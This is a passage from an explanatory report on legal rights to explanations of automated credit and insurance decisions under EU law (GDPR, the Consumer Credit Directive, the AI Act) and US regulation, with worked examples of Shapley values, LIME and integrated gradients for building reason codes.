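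The Court did suggest one form of explanation, though it did not require it. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2017, the same year they denied that the right existed.

For the refused loan, such an explanation could read: "We used your credit utilisation (80 per cent), your length of credit history (3 years) and your recent inquiries (4). Our system would have approved you if your utilisation had been 32 per cent or less and everything else had been the same. Fewer inquiries alone would not have changed the result." Removing all four inquiries would raise the score only to 592, which is still too low for approval.

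This tells the applicant more than the bare US list of factors. If the true utilisation is 30 per cent, the applicant can see the error. As the CJEU pointed out, the right to see and check personal data comes from the opening sentence of Article 15, not the provision about logic, so it covers all processing of personal data, including decisions that a person makes.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the agency had calculated one result for the phone operator and described another to CK, it would have to explain how it reached the result the operator used, and a clear account of the other result would not comply.

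#### Trade secrets and checking the answer

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that protecting trade secrets can limit the right of access, but said it cannot justify refusing all information. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must hand the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR rules out the Austrian provision because a member state cannot fix the result of this weighing in advance.

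Colorado lets the lender decide what to withhold as a trade secret. The European procedure is stricter with the controller, but it is slow for someone who wants a phone contract. The CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court found in CK's favour.

The CJEU did not go through the expert's list item by item, and it did not order the agency to give CK other people's scores. She may therefore be unable to test for herself whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that controllers could supply false information without being caught if people could not test explanations. In practice, authorities and courts have to do the checking, and they can demand the underlying material.

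### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Both cases depend on Article 22, which the European Commission proposed to change on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three exceptions. This would mostly have changed the emphasis, since the exceptions would have remained.

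A second, more substantive change concerns the contract exception. At present, an applicant can argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because a loan officer could have made the decision. The Commission wanted the exception to apply whether or not a human could have decided, which would make it much easier for lenders to rely on it instead of asking for consent.

EU legislation of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the Council's first draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council later moved partway back toward the Commission's position. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised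 recital stated the right not to be subject to automated processing.

The Presidency's draft of 21 May 2026, published in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores that right in Article 22 itself but still amends the article. Its recital says that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The draft therefore seems to drop the Commission's first change and keep the second.

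Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's final negotiating mandate on 21 October, and *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) has the same date. It is unclear whether the mandate kept the May compromise on Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* summarises the mandate's main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, but a summary could easily omit a clarification of one exception.

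The mandate has not yet changed the law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that Parliament had not adopted a position and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts one, and Article 22 applies in its original wording until the two sides agree.

Another part of the package, on access requests, could matter as much to refused applicants. The Commission proposed letting controllers reject a request from someone who abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might have made that accusation against an applicant who wanted an explanation to fight a refusal. The Council of the EU's May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. But it still gives a request made to harm a judicial procedure as an example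 of abuse, and a bank facing a lawsuit could try to use that.

### A broader right for consumer credit

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) gives borrowers a right that does not depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. Member states were required to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Because it is a directive, borrowers rely on the national law that implements it.

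Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision and whether or not the application is refused. If the consumer asks, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer if it used automated processing and inform them of their right to a human assessment.

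Explaining the "effects on the decision" means saying how the score affected the application, which a description of the model alone would not cover. The mention of risks is harder to interpret. It could require telling borrowers how often the system is wrong about people like them, but the article doesn't specify this.

The lender has this duty even if it bought the score from a bureau. It may not know the logic it has to explain, which is the problem that worried the CJEU in SCHUFA. The lender will then have to get the information from the bureau by contract, or the borrower will have to ask the bureau separately under the GDPR.

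### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the act's Annex III. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, select job applicants or decide on public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

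Article 86 of the AI Act, like the credit directive, can apply when a human takes the decision. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention the system's logic. An employer could perhaps comply by saying that software ranked the candidate in the bottom tenth, that a recruiter read only the top half of the applications, and that the ranking was based mainly on work experience.

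The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. For most consumer loans, it adds little to the GDPR and the credit directive. It matters more in hiring, insurance and mortgages, where a human often approves a machine's recommendation. Article 86 would probably not cover a loan formula that the lender's staff wrote by hand, because the act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The GDPR and the credit directive have no such exclusion.

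#### Whether the delay reaches Article 86

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with the main duties for systems listed in Annex III. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved those duties to 2 December 2027. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was adopted on 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Other dates in circulation probably refer to earlier steps, such as Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026).

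The delay to the high-risk duties may not cover Article 86, which is in the act's chapter on enforcement and remedies. The Commission proposed postponing only the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set duties for the organisations that make and use them. If the enacted delay covers only those sections, Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026.

Even then, a lender could argue that the right doesn't yet cover any system. Article 86 applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the first of those three sections. An applicant could reply that the list in Annex III exists and that a person's right to an explanation doesn't depend on the manufacturer's duties. The wording slightly favours the lender. Until a court settles the point, people can count on Article 86 only from 2 December 2027.

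### What each right requires an explanation to contain

None of these rights requires the lender to give its principal reasons in order of weight, as US credit law in effect does. Nor do they expressly require the lender to justify its threshold or show that the score predicts repayment.

| Right | When it applies | Start date | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The controller obtains data for solely automated decisions | 25 May 2018 | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
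| GDPR, Article 15 | The person asks about a solely automated decision, including a score on which a third party draws strongly | 25 May 2018 | The procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result, including which personal data the system used; also the significance and expected consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, and the consumer asks | 20 November 2026 | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
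| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a significant decision on a listed high-risk system, and the person considers it harmful | 2 December 2027 at the latest; arguably 2 August 2026 | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

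## Explanations owed to a regulator: insurance rates and bank models

The rights described so far belong to the person a decision affects. Insurance and bank supervisors also ask for explanations, but of whole models, sometimes before a model is used. Their staff are, in principle, trained to read formulas, test results and error rates, which the CJEU did not think an ordinary customer should have to decipher.

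### What an insurer files

In the United States, states do most of the insurance regulation. Their officials coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws and guidance but has no regulatory power of its own. State rating laws require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate is too high for the risk, and an inadequate one is too low to pay the expected claims. A rate is unfairly discriminatory if differences in premium do not match differences in expected losses and expenses, so two drivers with the same expected losses should pay the same. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of unfair discrimination, because it does not by itself rule out a factor that makes one ethnic group pay more on average, as long as the factor predicts losses.

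Car and home insurers file their rates with the state. Some states must approve the rates before insurers can use them, while others let insurers use them first and may object later. If a model produced the rates, many states expect the insurer to file the model too, with supporting evidence. The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a white paper, advises state officials on how to read these filings. An NAIC committee adopted it in December 2020, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Advances White Paper*.

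Most models in car and home rating plans at that time were generalised linear models (GLMs). A common version for expected losses is

$$E(Y) = e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m}$$

where $Y$ is the loss on a policy, the $x$s are features and the $\beta$s are weights estimated from past claims. The exponential turns each weight into a multiplier. If the weight on a recent at-fault accident is 0.223, expected losses are $e^{0.223} = 1.25$ times as high with an accident as without one, which would support a 25 per cent surcharge.

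A reviewer will want to know how precise that weight is. Its standard error measures how much it would vary across different samples of drivers. With a standard error of 0.05, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.13 to 1.38, and the surcharge looks sound. With the same weight but a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from 0.93 to 1.68, so the data can't rule out that drivers with an accident are cheaper to insure. As the NAIC points out, a GLM in effect treats its data as fully credible however little there is, and the uncertainty may appear only in the standard errors and intervals. Reviewers can also ask for the p-value, which is the probability of getting a weight at least this far from zero if the feature had no effect.

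The insurer must also explain why an accident should affect the premium, which is easy to do but would be harder for a factor such as the driver's occupation. The filed rates may differ from the model's output because insurers adjust the multipliers before they file. For example, an insurer might cut the 25 per cent surcharge to 15 per cent to keep customers. The NAIC therefore wants evidence that validates the rating plan as well as the model behind it.

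The NAIC ranks the items by importance, and reviewers don't request them all at once. The first level covers basics such as the model's type, variables, assumptions and fit to the data. Reviewers typically ask for the most detailed level only if they are seriously concerned that the rates break the legal standard.

### What replaces the coefficients in a tree model

A gradient-boosted model has no single weight for an accident, because an accident's effect can depend on the driver's other features. P-values and some other items on the GLM list have no direct equivalent in such a model. The NAIC's *Adaptation of the GLM Information Items* (2021) rewrote the list for random forests, which average many trees grown separately. The task force has since added appendices for other types of model.

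For boosted trees, a reviewer can ask for the settings (the number of trees, their depth and how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones) and for the model's accuracy on policies that the insurer held back from training. Variable importance ranks the features by how much the model relies on them overall, usually without giving a direction. Partial dependence does give a direction. To compute it for feature $j$, the insurer sets that feature to the same value $v$ for every policyholder, leaves their other features alone and averages the predictions:

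$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, x_{i,-j})$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for policyholder $i$'s other features.

Suppose half the policyholders are under 25. The model predicts annual losses of $600 for a young driver without an accident and $900 for one with an accident, but $400 for an older driver either way. Partial dependence rises from $500 without an accident to $650 with one, so an accident appears to add $150, although it adds $300 for young drivers and nothing for older ones. A GLM can include the same interaction, but only if the modeller adds it as a separate term, which the reviewer then sees in the filing. Plotting pairs of features would expose this interaction in the tree model, but a model with 50 features has 1,225 pairs.

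Many state insurance departments have no actuary on staff. They can send a model to the NAIC for a free technical review, described in a draft manual (NAIC, 2025). To save resources, the NAIC's staff would concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors operating in at least ten states, and do at most two initial reviews a month for any one state. The draft's checklist of what a state must submit covered only GLMs, with checklists for other models to follow. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or test whether its variables correlate with unlawful characteristics, leaving those judgements to the state.

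### Whether a correlation with losses is enough

Insurers have usually justified a rating factor by showing that it predicts losses. The actuarial profession's long-standing standard on risk classification does not require actuaries to show that the factor causes those losses.

In a draft of the white paper, regulators went further and asked modellers to "go beyond correlation" and document a basic causal understanding of how variables relate to risk. The insurers' trade association NAMIC quotes this draft in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, and objects that the rating statutes contain no such requirement and that a white paper cannot add one. The free-market think tank R Street (2019) similarly objected to new standards in a document presented as best practices, and feared that insurers would have to reveal trade secrets. Under the appendix that the NAIC adopted,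 insurers should offer a rational explanation that goes beyond correlation, but they need not prove causation. A factor without an explanation gets closer scrutiny but is not automatically rejected.

NAMIC seems right about the statutes. A factor that reliably predicts losses meets the actuarial standard even if no one knows why it works. But there is a statistical reason to ask for a rationale. An insurer that tests 1,000 variables unrelated to losses at the 5 per cent level can expect about 50 of them to look significant, and a reviewer who sees only those 50 can't tell that they arose by chance. A rationale helps because a variable with a plausible mechanism is less likely to be a chance result.

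Testing on new data is a better defence, because people are good at inventing causal explanations once they have seen the result. If the model had given a discount for a recent accident, somebody would have said that accidents make people drive more carefully. A rationale is more credible if the modeller wrote it down before looking at the data, but a reviewer reading a finished filing usually cannot check that.

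Credit-based insurance scores, which predict claims from a person's credit history, are the longest-running example. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that these scores predict car insurance claims, but it is not obvious why someone who pays bills late should cost a car insurer more. R Street's *Some States Jumping the Gun on Predictive Modeling Review* criticized Maine's regulator for beginning to demand previously undisclosed details about models that use these scores.

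A policyholder whose premium rises because of such a score learns far less than the reviewer. The FCRA requires a notice that names the credit bureau. Many states have also adopted a model law that requires the insurer to describe up to four main factors, and "poor credit history" is too vague to count as one. The insurer doesn't have to say how much each factor added to the premium, or why a factor such as late payments is related to car accidents.

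Federal law can require an insurer to notify a policyholder whose premium increases because of their credit. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer's premium counts as an increase only if it is higher than it would have been if the insurer had ignored the customer's credit. Someone with average credit can therefore pay more than the best-rated customers without receiving a notice.

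### Newer rules on insurers' use of AI

The white paper is mainly about pricing, but insurers also use models to screen applicants, handle claims and look for fraud. The NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, covers all of these uses. It takes effect only in states that issue it, and about half have done so. Regulators in those states expect each insurer to have a written programme for governing and testing its AI systems and overseeing vendors, and the bulletin lists the documents an examiner may request. It applies existing insurance law and gives policyholders no new right to an explanation.

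The NAIC then developed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of standard questions for examiners. Twelve states began a pilot on 2 March 2026, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026). The questions extend to details of the data that individual models use. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) explains that states rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, and that some insurers may have to take part. Under the NAIC's timeline (2026), regulators would revise the tool after the pilot and consider adopting it in November 2026.

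Colorado went further in 2021 with Senate Bill 21-169. Insurers that comply with this statute are largely exempt from the state's new AI law. It covers external consumer data, such as credit scores and purchasing habits, and models that use such data. Under the statute, using a variable that correlates with race is unfair discrimination if it leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for one racial group and those outcomes go beyond the variable's reasonable correlation with losses and costs. Insurers therefore can no longer justify a factor just by showing that it predicts losses, because the size of its effect on the group must also be proportionate to that correlation.

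Colorado's Division of Insurance applied governance rules under the statute to life insurers in November 2023 and extended them to health insurers and private car insurers in October 2025. An insurer must keep an inventory of its external data and models, document how it tests them, and have a process for giving consumers the information they need to act on an adverse decision. The division also drafted a rule in 2023 that prescribed statistical tests for racial disparities in life insurance.

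New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. A circular letter sets out how the department reads existing law and is not itself a regulation. The department expects the relationship between a variable and the risk to be both statistically significant and rational. Insurers should also test for disproportionate effects on protected groups and look for less discriminatory alternatives. Under the letter, an insurer that refuses applicants or charges them more because of external data must tell them what information it relied on and where it came from. The insurer can't cite a vendor's proprietary algorithm as a reason to withhold specifics.

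### Bank models after SR 11-7

US bank supervisors examine how well a bank controls its own models, but they do not generally approve a credit model before the bank uses it. From 2011, their main reference was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", meaning that experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes should criticise a model throughout its life. It also keeps three components of validation. Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design makes sense, outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what happened, and ongoing monitoring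 checks whether it still works as conditions change.

Only the first component clearly calls for an explanation. For the loan formula, a validator could ask why each inquiry subtracts ten points and compare the answer with repayment records. For models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They do not specify how faithful the interpretability measures must be. A bank could also choose benchmarking, which would not explain either model if both are opaque.

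The new guidance is limited in force and scope. Banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism for doing so, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions itself. They also withdrew older documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models among them.

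In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from incorrect or misused model outputs, and in 2026 they narrowed this to adverse *financial* consequences. The change matters for applicants because if a model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that is now a model risk mainly to the extent that it costs the bank money.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap on generative and agentic AI with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title uses an executive order's term for artificial intelligence. The framework mentions credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, so the April guidance remains the main text for a boosted-tree credit model. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several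 factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a system's risk. The OCC also acknowledges that a system's opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but none of this creates a requirement.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that models reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible". His colleague Phillip Basil said the OCC was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)).

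Applicants keep their rights under Regulation B, so LeFlore's complaint is fairer as a point about enforcement. Bank examiners are among the few outsiders who can compare a bank's stated reasons with its model, and the OCC could have told them to do so. Basil also has a minor point, because the OCC tells examiners that banks need no separate risk appetite for AI (a stated limit on how much AI risk to accept) but suggests in its governance section that a board may set one.

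FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives a fuller account of how banks handle explanations. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, wrote it with banks in a working group convened under an OCC programme. It treats adverse action notices and model-risk management in separate chapters. It also warns against studying a scoring model in isolation, because fixed rules and human reviewers can limit or override the score. A bank might explain its model perfectly to a supervisor and still leave out the reason most of its applicants are turned down. The framework reflects the experience of large banks that build these models themselves, so it is a good guide to what such banks do but weaker evidence that their methods work.

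Canada's rules will apply to more institutions and more kinds of model. Guideline E-23, from the federal Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect for banks and insurers on 1 May 2027 and explicitly covers AI. Each institution must keep an inventory of its models, rate their risk and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. Explainability is one of several things the institution must manage in proportion to the risk, and close monitoring or limits on use might make up for a model that nobody can fully explain. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, therefore probably overstates the requirement by describing the guideline as a deadline to prove to regulators how AI makes decisions.

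### Faults in a model and faults in a file

A supervisor who has the documentation for a whole model can find faults that accurate notices would never reveal. Suppose the lender in the loan example takes off 10 points per inquiry when the repayment data justify only 3. It refuses an applicant with 50 per cent utilisation, three years of history and four inquiries, who scores 582 but would score 610 with the correct weight. The notice accurately lists "number of recent inquiries" as a reason. The fault shows up only across many borrowers, when those with several inquiries default less often than their scores predict. Even then the evidence is incomplete, because the lender has no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

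The notice goes to the applicant, who knows whether the data are right. Suppose the lender has the wrong utilisation for 100 of its 10,000 applicants. The formula can still be sound and the validation report accurate, because errors in 1 per cent of files barely affect the model's overall performance. A supervisor would have to audit individual files to find the errors, but an applicant who owes very little and reads that utilisation counted against them has reason to suspect a mistake. Complaints could also help the supervisor trace the cause. If 40 of the 100 applicants complained and all held the same bank's card, the bank had probably not reported its credit limits.

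The NAIC asks insurance reviewers to consider both levels. They should look at how much a new rating plan would change individual policyholders' premiums and how the insurer could explain those changes to them. But the NAIC shares its own reports on models only with regulators, so a policyholder who suspects that a rating factor is faulty can't find out whether a reviewer suspected the same thing.

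## Feature attribution: dividing a score among its inputs

Lenders whose models do not give separate points for each factor commonly build their reason codes from feature attributions. Attribution methods take the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline and divide it among the features.

### Shapley values

The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In a credit model, SHAP treats the features as the members and the score as the winnings.

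Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time and noting how much the expected score changes at each step. The change can depend on which features came earlier, so Shapley's rule averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$, $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is any group of features that does not include $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in that group. The term $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the features in $S$ are known, so the bracket is the change in the expected score when $j$ joins the group. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so $3! = 3 \times 2 \times 1$ (and $0! = 1$). The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With three features, it is 1/3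 when $j$ comes first, 1/3 when $j$ comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two orders in which $j$ comes second.

The rule is the only one that has all four properties listed in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). The attributions add up to the whole gap. Two features that always contribute equally get equal shares. A feature that never changes the expected score gets zero. If two models are added together, each feature's attribution in the combined model is the sum of its attributions in the two models.

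### Simulating a missing feature

The formula needs the expected score for every group of known features, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. SHAP fills the gaps with other people's data. In the loan example, the refused applicant has 80 per cent utilisation, three years of history and four inquiries. To find the expected score from utilisation alone, the software:

1. keeps utilisation at 80 per cent;
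2. copies the other two features from a past applicant, say 12 years and one inquiry;
3. scores this composite person, who gets 660 − 80 + 48 − 10 = 618;
4. repeats this with many other past applicants and averages the scores.

If past applicants average ten years of history and two inquiries, the result is 600. With no features known, the expected score is the overall average of 640, so learning the applicant's utilisation lowers it by 40 points. Learning the history lowers it by another 28, to 572, and learning the inquiries lowers it by 20, to the actual score of 552. The order doesn't matter here because each feature in the formula has the same effect whatever the others are.

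These are the same 40, 28 and 20 points produced by the Regulation B commentary's comparison with all applicants. For any model that only adds up weighted features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so a lender can calculate it with simple arithmetic instead of SHAP.

For other models the calculation takes much longer. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, so SHAP software either samples some of them or uses a shortcut designed for that type of model. The shortcut for trees takes milliseconds per applicant on a typical 500-tree credit model, according to *SHAP in Practice*, an online textbook chapter for credit modellers.

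The proof that Shapley's rule is unique holds for a given $v$, which the people who set up the software have to choose. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that every variant satisfies the same axioms for its own $v$. Two lenders can therefore both use Shapley values correctly and get different numbers for the same applicant and model. Vendors sometimes make too much of the proof. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models to lenders, calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain such models.

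### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a complex model's output for one case by fitting a simple model around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The software generates many variations of the case and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to these outputs, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original, and reports the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

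The user must choose how many features to keep and how close a variation must be to the original case to count. Suppose a model penalises utilisation above 70 per cent, and the applicant is at 80. If only variations within five points of 80 count, the penalty applies to all of them and utilisation seems not to matter. If the range extends well below 70, utilisation gets a large weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear near the case.

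Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo point out a further difficulty with refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). A refused applicant may be far from anyone the lender would approve, and a local approximation may not hold over that distance.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), was designed for neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the applicant's data $x$ and adds up the slope of the output $F$ along the way:

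$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The slope $\partial F/\partial x_j$ is how fast the output changes with feature $j$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The attributions again add up to the gap. On the loan formula, where every slope is constant, they are also 40, 28 and 20. The method doesn't suit tree models because their outputs change in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

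Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently when features interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline has both at 0, and the applicant has 1 and 3. The first feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

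### When two factors work together

Suppose a second lender starts every applicant at 620 and subtracts 60 points only if utilisation is above 70 per cent and there are at least four inquiries. The applicant from the loan example meets both conditions, scores 560 and misses the cut-off of 600. The baseline is someone who meets neither condition.

If the software reveals utilisation first, the score stays the same, then drops by 60 when the software reveals the inquiries. If it reveals the inquiries first, the score drops by 60 only when it reveals utilisation. Shapley's rule averages the two orders and attributes 30 points of the drop to each factor.

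An applicant who read those numbers as advice would conclude that cutting utilisation was worth 30 points, which would bring the score only to 590. In fact it would bring it to 620, and so would having one inquiry fewer. Now suppose a third lender subtracts the 60 points if either condition holds:

| | Both conditions needed | Either condition enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to utilisation | 30 | 30 |
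| Attribution to inquiries | 30 | 30 |
| Points regained by fixing utilisation only | 60 | 0 |
| Points regained by fixing inquiries only | 60 | 0 |
| Points regained by fixing both | 60 | 60 |

The two lenders would produce identical attributions, but the applicant would need to do different things to get approved by each. So an attribution doesn't show what would change the result. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) proves a similar result about evidence of default: two factors can each get half the total whether removing either one destroys all the evidence or none of it.

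Shapley's rule is working correctly here. Both factors contributed to the refusal, the rule treats them alike, and a US notice could properly list both. Problems arise when someone uses the numbers for another purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that the game-theory problem the rule solves does not match the purposes people want to use its solution for.

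An alternative is to change one factor at a time and measure how far the score moves. Zest AI rejects this method because it cannot account for interactions between factors. In the third lender's model, for example, changing any one factor alone leaves the score the same, so the method would find no reason for the refusal.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

SHAP creates composite people by copying features from past applicants at random, which can produce someone with a three-year credit history and a twenty-year-old credit card. The model's training data included no such people, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary.

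Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this by filling the gaps only with values that fit the known features. But to calculate it, they suggested assuming that features are independent, which brings the odd composites back. Researchers call the first version conditional (or observational) and the second marginal (or interventional).

Suppose the first lender also records each applicant's card balance, which its formula does not use. Every applicant has the same total credit limit, so anyone who knows the balance can work out the utilisation. History and inquiries are unrelated to balance or utilisation.

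If SHAP breaks the correlation between balance and utilisation, changing the balance never affects the score, so balance gets zero and utilisation keeps its 40 points. If SHAP keeps the correlation, revealing the balance also reveals the utilisation. Whichever of the two is revealed first gets all 40 points and the other gets none, so each averages 20. Length of history, at 28, then becomes the top reason, and balance ties with inquiries even though the model does not use balance.

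Listing the balance would violate Regulation B, because the model did not score it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this rule to the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination, because without it a lender could cite an innocuous factor to hide a forbidden one. An unused feature can also receive credit in a real model. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values ranked it as highly important because it was correlated with features the model did use.

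Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and reset up to ten features to the average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the version that breaks correlations. The test favours that version almost by design, because for a linear model that version ranks features by how far resetting them would move the prediction. In a second test, they simulated patients' response to a drug, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40, which is what a biologist would want.

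Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence between features can make explanations very wrong, even for a linear model. But they measure error against the conditional version, so their warning matters less to a lender that only needs to report what its model used. The conditional version also requires estimates of how every group of features varies with every other. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds it highly sensitive to sparse data, and researchers are still looking for better estimates, most recently with large pretrained models in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

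Breaking correlations is the better choice for an adverse action notice, and *SHAP in Practice* also recommends it for reason codes. A lender checking for discrimination may want the version that preserves correlations, because it can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through features that stand in for it.

### From attributions to a notice

Turning attributions into a letter takes several more steps, and at each one a person's choice can change the stated reasons. The online lender Upstart describes its procedure in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. That page and Zest AI's white paper are promotional, so they show what the companies say they do, not how accurate their notices are.

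The lender first decides which model to explain. Some have proposed explaining a neural network through a simpler stand-in model. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, tried this with a logistic regression built on the same 30 features, and the reasons or their order changed for 95 per cent of consumers. They work for Equifax, a credit bureau that sells a competing kind of neural network, but the result is a good argument against stand-ins.

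#### Choosing the baseline

According to *SHAP in Practice*, lenders most commonly compare the applicant with the average applicant, and some use the average approved applicant. McBurnett and colleagues describe an older industry standard, "points below maximum", which compares the applicant with the best possible value of each feature. If the loan formula's best values are no utilisation, 30 years of history and no inquiries, the applicant loses 80 points for utilisation, 108 for history and 40 for inquiries, so history becomes the top reason.

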